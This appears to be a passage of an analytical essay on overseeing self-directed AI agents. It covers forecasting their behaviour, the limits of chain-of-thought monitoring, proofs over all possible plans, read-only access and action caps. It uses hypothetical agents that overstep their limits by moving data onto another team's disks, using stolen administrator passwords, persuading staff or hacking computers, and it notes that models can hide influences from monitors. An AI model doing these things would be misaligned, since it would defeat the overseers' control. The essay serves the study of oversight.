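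Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always chooses its most probable token, doesn't reliably make its runs repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates still varied between runs, sometimes more than with the randomness on, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed can't stop a web page from changing or a connection from timing out. In one case from *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), an agent ran twice with identical instructions and the same recorded seed. It won all six comparisons with a reference agent in the first run, but lost all six in the second after getting stuck checking the same log.

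Randomness can also mislead someone who re-runs an agent from a chosen step to see whether that step mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that re-running also redraws every later random choice. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) gives the example of a toy agent that scores 1 in its original run. Its first step is a coin toss that affects nothing, and its second is a coin toss that largely decides the score. Re-running from either step gives an average score of 0.5, because re-running from the first also repeats the second. Both steps therefore appear to be worth half a point. If the later random draws keep their original values, changing the first step makes no difference, as it should, and changing the second still lowers the average by half a point. Even this method fails on about one run in ten, when two effects of the second step cancel out. Bogdan and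 colleagues avoid the problem differently, by comparing two large sets of completions instead of comparing new runs with a single old one.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of random sampling from those of an agent's choice of strategy. Three agents carried out computer tasks under three conditions: ordinary sampling; temperature 0 with the server's sources of variation also controlled; and temperature 0 with a written plan that the agent reused in every run. The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

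| Agent | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and a reused plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing the sampling helped two agents and hurt the third. Adding a fixed plan then helped one agent, made little difference to another and hurt the remaining one. If changes of strategy between runs were the main cause of unreliability, a fixed plan should have helped all three. But the plan was only a general outline, and the agents still chose every click. The experiment also measured only success, so it can't show whether the runs became more alike.

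No study seems to have run the same model many times both as a fixed procedure and as a self-directed agent and compared how much the resulting plans varied, so it isn't clear which would vary more. Suppose a self-directed agent working on a proof is equally likely to check a doubtful lemma or rewrite the whole argument. It submits a sound proof 90% of the time after checking and 50% of the time after rewriting, so it succeeds 70% of the time overall. If a sound proof counts as 1 and a flawed one as 0, the variance of its result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The choice between checking and rewriting accounts for 0.04 of that, and chance within each option accounts for the other 0.17. A fixed procedure that always checked the lemma would have a variance of 0.09, but one that always rewrote the argument would have a variance of 0.25, making its result harder to predict than the self-directed agent's.

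## What an overseer can know without a list of plans

According to premise 5, an overseer who can neither list an agent's plans nor predict which one it will choose cannot foresee them. But the overseer may still be able to forecast some feature of a run, such as whether it will succeed. The overseer may also have a guarantee that covers every plan, such as a proof that no plan can change a certain file.

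### Forecasts before the run

Before a run starts, an overseer has only the agent's record on other work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that carry over from one kind of task to another. They gathered 345,667 published records of agents at work, from 80 models on tasks such as customer service, software engineering and research. They removed unsuitable records and limited how many came from any one combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), which left 27,803 for analysis.

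A language model labelled each step an agent took, for example as planning or analysing a result. The researchers used these labels and the agents' choice of words to calculate 318 features of each run, such as how often one kind of step followed another. They kept only the features that were stable across a model's runs on one kind of task, which left 179. The differences between models also had to be similar on other kinds of task, which left 118, and large enough to tell the models apart, which left 79. The researchers reduced these to six traits, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

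A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful. GPT-5.1 was the least planful, and in one example it planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands. An overseer who follows an agent's messages would get more warning from a planful model, if the model does what it says. Planful models also succeeded more often, but the correlation was only 0.38, so planfulness accounts for about 14% of the variation in success between models. An overseer can't rely on asking a model about its habits instead of watching it, because the correlations between the six traits and the models' own answers to a personality questionnaire averaged only 0.11 in absolute value.

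These traits are averages over many runs. A feature could pass the last test even if only 10% of its variation lay between models and the rest lay between runs of the same model. An overseer who knows how a model usually works could therefore still be wrong about its next run. The traits also describe how an agent goes about its work, not what it decides to do. One planful server agent might announce that it is about to delete temporary files, and another might announce the same about the backups. The study left out runs with several agents or branching searches, so its results may not apply to systems like Dahal and colleagues' controller and workers, which make many of the choices that the argument is about.

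### Forecasts during the run

Once the agent has started thinking, an overseer has more evidence of what it will do. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave five open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. The models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and the researchers tried to predict from the chain of thought whether a model would comply.

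The best method tested for predicting refusals was a probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. On one set of requests, the probe had an F1 score of 69 out of 100, while a small version of GPT-4.1 that read the chain of thought scored 52. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the method predicted. The written reasoning could be misleading, because a model might note that a request was illegal and then answer it anyway. In a smaller test, the probe also did better than human readers. People who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than people who had seen none, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as text length.

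The probe's score rose steadily as it covered more of the chain of thought, from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable forecast requires about half the chain. Probes trained on complete chains did better at early forecasting than probes trained specifically for it, which suggests that the response was often settled well before the model stopped writing.

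This forecast has only two possible results, refusing or complying, which someone chose in advance, so it wouldn't show what instructions a compliant model was about to give. Chan and colleagues also tested only this one behaviour, in models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason, so the figure of half the chain may not hold elsewhere. Waiting that long is also riskier with an agent that acts as it goes than with a model that only answers questions, because the agent may already have carried out fifty commands by the middle of its run.

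In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) forecast whether agents of this second kind would succeed at a task. Their system, Precog-RM, turns each action the agent takes, and each response it gets, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines these lists into a single point for the whole run. Using a few finished runs of the same task, it calculates one average point for the successful runs and another for the failed runs. It forecasts success if a new run's point is closer to the average for successful runs. The researchers tested it on three models doing customer service, calling software functions and diagnosing simulated patients.

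They measured Precog-RM's forecasts by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the forecaster scores a randomly chosen successful run higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dahal and colleagues' controller had an AUROC of 0.88, since its verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time. Precog-RM's AUROC for finished runs ranged from 0.78, on one set of medical tasks, to 0.95, on one set of customer service tasks.

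Even when a forecaster has a high AUROC, most of its alarms can be false if few runs fail. Suppose a forecaster with an AUROC of about 0.95 flags 88% of the runs that will fail and 12% of those that will succeed. If 5,000 of 10,000 runs fail, it flags 4,400 failures and 600 successes, so 88% of its alarms are right. If only 100 fail, it flags 88 failures and 1,188 successes, so about 7% of its alarms are right.

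Failures were fairly common in Gill and colleagues' tests because the researchers discarded any task on which every trial run succeeded or every one failed, which removed 78 of the 278 customer service tasks. They had to do this because measuring how well a forecaster separates successes from failures on a task requires both. Most of the discarded tasks are probably easy to forecast, because the next run will usually go like the others. But the filter would also remove a task on which an agent does well in every trial but would cause a disaster once in 10,000 runs. Precog-RM couldn't warn of that disaster, because it needs at least one failed run of the task for comparison.

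Forecasts were also less accurate before the end of a run. The researchers trained a version of Precog-RM for unfinished runs and let it forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold. At a 90% threshold, it made an early forecast in 45% of the customer service runs and was right 84% of the time. For function calling, it made one in 37% of runs and was right 90% of the time. Stopping those runs at that point would have saved 20% of all steps in customer service and 16% in function calling. If those runs were of typical length, the forecasts came a little over halfway through, which is close to Chan and colleagues' figure. On the medical tasks, the early forecasts were hardly better than chance.

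The medical tasks are hard to forecast partly because a model can reach different diagnoses from the same evidence. Gill and colleagues returned to the point just before the final diagnosis in 200 runs of each model and had the same model write the diagnosis ten more times. Depending on the model, all ten diagnoses received the same grade in only 40% to 61% of runs. In the rest, the same interview and test results led to a right diagnosis on some attempts and a wrong one on others. Even a forecaster that knew each run's exact chance of success would have had an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. With a fourth model, GPT-5.6-Terra, all ten grades agreed in 95% of runs. This result covers only one model on one benchmark, but it is evidence against the idea that stronger models are always harder to predict.

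Precog-RM doesn't use the chain of thought. One of the three models disclosed its reasoning, but adding this reasoning to simpler forecasters didn't improve their forecasts on the customer service tasks. An overseer may therefore be able to forecast success without following the reasoning, so the difficulty in premise 3 doesn't rule out this kind of forecast. However, the method depends heavily on familiar work. Precog-RM did no better than an untrained copy of the same network on a benchmark that was missing from its training.

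### Forecasts after one run

An overseer who has watched a complete run may want to know whether another would end the same way. The direct way to find out is to run the agent many more times, which is slow and expensive. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models to estimate this from the text of a single run. They also trained models to predict how much removing a given part of the prompt would change the outcome.

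Each forecaster began as a copy of the model it was meant to forecast. To create training examples for the first question, the researchers ran that model ten times on each problem and counted how often the other runs gave the same answer. The problems were mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and made their own estimates without this training. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with two billion weights, as rank correlations between the forecasts and the measured values. A correlation of 1 means the forecaster put every case in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

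| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The trained forecaster did better on both questions and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. A run's text apparently contains signs of how settled the answer is, but even a very able reader misses them without practice on that model. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, the main model in the study, a forecaster that saw the question, reasoning and answer had a correlation of 0.568 for repeated answers, while one that saw only the question and answer had 0.316. For the question about the prompt, leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference (0.723 against 0.714), so the forecaster must have learned to answer that question mostly from the prompt and the answer.

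The skill carried over poorly to new kinds of problem. When Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two of the three kinds and tested it on the third, its correlations for repeated answers were 0.242 for factual claims, 0.118 for word problems and 0.005 for logic puzzles. Further training on the new kind raised these to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438. An overseer who gives an agent unfamiliar work would therefore need new examples. Repeating an agent's run ten times is harder than repeating a puzzle if each run takes hours and changes real files.

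None of these studies forecast the content of a plan that nobody had seen. A forecast that the server agent will succeed doesn't distinguish between deleting temporary files and moving data to another team's disks, because both free the space. A forecast of repeatability is more informative after the agent has moved the data. If a forecaster then gives a 90% chance that it would do so again, the overseer can expect the same plan on the same task. But the agent may never face the same task again, since the disks will hold different files next time.

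Levy and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could learn to predict any property that a computer can label automatically. A company could label its old runs by whether the agent touched the backups, and train a forecaster to warn before the agent touches them again. That would help with an unexpected plan, which the overseer had listed but thought unlikely. It would help much less with an unlisted plan, because nobody would have thought to create the label.

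### What a written trace can show

If the agent writes out its reasoning, the overseer could look for the plan there. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a visible chain of thought is not necessarily faithful or monitorable. It is faithful if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a given reader, human or machine, can use the text and the answer to detect what they are looking for. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one property is not enough to establish the other.

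In the first experiment, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that was linked to written statements identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, whereas suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that something related to the written reasoning affected the answer.

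A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but it matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The jury accepted this, although it had all the information it needed to find the mistake. Human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors.

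In the second experiment, the researchers told the same DeepSeek model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and it gave that answer on 112 of 398 questions. In all 22 selected cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor. In a similar selection of cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert. The researchers tried seven times to find a specific place inside the model where the endorsement took effect, but failed, and they could not confirm that those mentions described the endorsement's real influence.

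An overseer can use a chain of thought even if no one has proved that it is faithful. If it contains "I will move the data to the other team's disks", the overseer can block the move or ask about it. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, a model followed a hint without mentioning it. The developer may also show only a summary, which can leave out hesitations and changes of mind, as Li and colleagues point out. A warning in the chain of thought comes only after the run has started, but it may still let the overseer stop a plan they did not foresee.

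### Guarantees over all plans

A forecast can be right almost every time and still miss a rare plan that causes harm. A guarantee also covers rare plans if its assumptions are true, but establishing one requires an overseer to reason about plans without knowing what they are.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs one can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they decided to run it, relying on how it searched rather than on knowing its moves. The entry adds that an agent deciding whether to think for another minute is in a similar position. A chess player that could examine its own thinking wouldn't spend the extra minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be. A self-directed agent therefore relies on reasoning it hasn't yet done whenever it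 chooses to keep thinking.

Researchers developed the idea mainly for agents that build more capable successors or rewrite their own code. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain, Vinge's Principle means that the first agent can't simply check what a smarter successor would do in every situation. Arbital therefore gives the rule that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every" and "there is". Instead of naming an action and showing that it is safe, the first agent tries to prove that

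for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe.

The letter *a* stands for any action, and proving the statement doesn't require knowing which one the successor will take. One way to make the statement true is to build a successor that acts only after proving that its action is safe. If everything it proves is true, all its actions are safe.

The first agent may be unable to establish that last condition. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore has trouble proving that a successor with the same system will prove only truths. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. They describe only partial solutions, and say that many of the difficulties carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport,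 2025) studies agents that choose by expected utility instead of proof, and sketches conditions under which they would keep their properties over time.

People who oversee today's agents can often avoid this problem by proving something about the agent's surroundings instead of its reasoning. How much they can prove depends on the agent's job. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general in charge of a whole war. Existing methods could verify that the drone follows certain rules of engagement. The general poses a different problem because it needs the freedom to invent strategies nobody has considered.

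### An agent that can only read

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's accounts, and its access to the accounts database is read-only. The overseer can reason as follows:

1. The agent can affect the database only by sending it commands.
2. The database refuses every command from the agent that would change its contents.
3. Each command therefore leaves the contents as they were, and so does any sequence of commands, however long.

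The argument holds however the agent chooses its commands, whether the agent follows a fixed procedure, directs itself or is far more intelligent than its overseer. If a run consists of 100 commands, each chosen from 50 options, there are about 10^170 possible sequences. The argument covers all of them, including any that the agent would choose only once in 10,000 runs, which testing could easily miss.

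The first step is the weak one, because it assumes the description of the agent's access is complete. The agent might find an administrator's password in one of the tables and log in with it. It might persuade an employee to make a change, or save a report in a folder that another program loads into the database every night. In each case, the accounts change even though the database rejects every command it was supposed to reject.

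Soares and Fallenstein give a real example of an incomplete description. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported on an evolutionary algorithm they had set to make an oscillator. The algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A valid proof about the simulated board could therefore still have been wrong about the real one.

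So the overseer still needs a list, but of the ways an agent can affect the database rather than of the agent's plans. This list can be much shorter, and the overseer can shorten it further by removing stored passwords, cutting off the agent's email and switching off the nightly import. But somebody still has to think of every entry, and an agent that looks where its overseers don't may find a route they missed, as the server agent did with the forgotten storage link. Self-direction therefore remains a concern, though a smaller one.

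The guarantee also covers only what it states. An agent that can't change the accounts might still send a copy of them to a competitor. Read-only access won't work for an agent that has to free disk space, since it must delete or move something. The overseer could restrict it to deleting files in the temporary folder, and prove that nothing outside that folder will change. But if the only copy of the payroll data were in that folder, the agent could delete it without violating the guarantee.

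### Checking a result that nobody foresaw

Sometimes an overseer can let an agent reach a result by any route and check the result before anyone relies on it. Mathematics is the clearest case. An agent looking for a proof of a conjecture may abandon many approaches before it succeeds with one that no mathematician has considered.

Suppose the finished proof is ten million lines long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take nearly a year. But if the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, nobody has to read it all to find out whether it is valid.

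Lean offers a guarantee of the same form as the one about the database. For every file, if Lean accepts it as a proof of a statement, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the file or how many failed attempts came first. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, and that the checking program works properly. Both are usually far easier than understanding a proof of that length.

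Open-ended plans have no such checker, partly because nobody can state precisely what a good plan is. The server staff can easily test whether a disk has more free space, but they can't write a formal statement of "free the space without doing anything we would object to". The effects of a plan also depend on facts that may not be written down anywhere. Whether it is harmless to move data to another team's disks depends on what that team was about to store there. A checker that used only the text of the plan couldn't detect the problem. Carrying out the plan would reveal it, but by then the other team might have run out of space.

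Partial checks are possible. Programmers test software that an agent has written, and Li and colleagues suggest confirming a reported security flaw by carrying out the attack. These checks cover only the properties they test. Even Lean checks only the finished file, so it would accept a valid proof if the agent had broken into other people's computers to get more processing power for its search.

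### Limiting the number of actions

An overseer who can neither restrict an agent's access enough nor check its plans can still limit how far a plan goes before somebody looks at it. Under Osogami's proposal, for example, a regulator would let agents take longer sequences of actions on their own only as evidence of their safety builds up.

Osogami presents this as an addition to rules based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold misses abilities that come from reasoning during a run. The computation in a run is also hard to count, because agents can work in parallel, store results for later use and go on learning. Actions are easier to count, because the designers decide which ones are available to an agent and its operators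 can see when it takes one.

In this proposal, an action is something that affects the outside world, such as a call to another program. Reasoning steps don't count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between actions, and the regulator doesn't need to predict its reasoning. When the agent reaches the limit, it can consult a person, and a new sequence may begin after that person intervenes.

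The proposal assumes that one more action adds little risk, which isn't always true. Suppose the server agent moves one gigabyte at a time to a disk with 100 gigabytes free. The first 99 moves cause no trouble, but the hundredth fills the disk and stops the other team's programs. A regulator who had seen only sequences of up to 99 moves would have good evidence for allowing 100. Raising the limit slowly would keep the first accident of this kind small, but it wouldn't prevent it.

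The evidence is also hard to gather. Ten possible actions allow a million sequences of six, so for longer sequences a regulator can test only a tiny fraction. The evidence would come from the sequences that agents usually choose, which might not include a rare but dangerous one. Even a low limit doesn't protect against harm from a single action. One command can delete a folder or start a program that performs thousands of further operations.

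Osogami calls the limit "neither a novel idea nor a sufficient solution" and leaves several questions open, including what should count as one action and how to make sure agents stop at the limit. Another open question is what to do about agents that work together by chance, since each might stay within its own limit while their combined actions go far beyond it.

A limit on the number of actions works best together with limits on access. An agent with read-only access to the database cannot change the accounts however long it runs, so the overseer needs no cap to prevent changes. The overseer might still need one to limit how much account data the agent could copy before somebody noticed.
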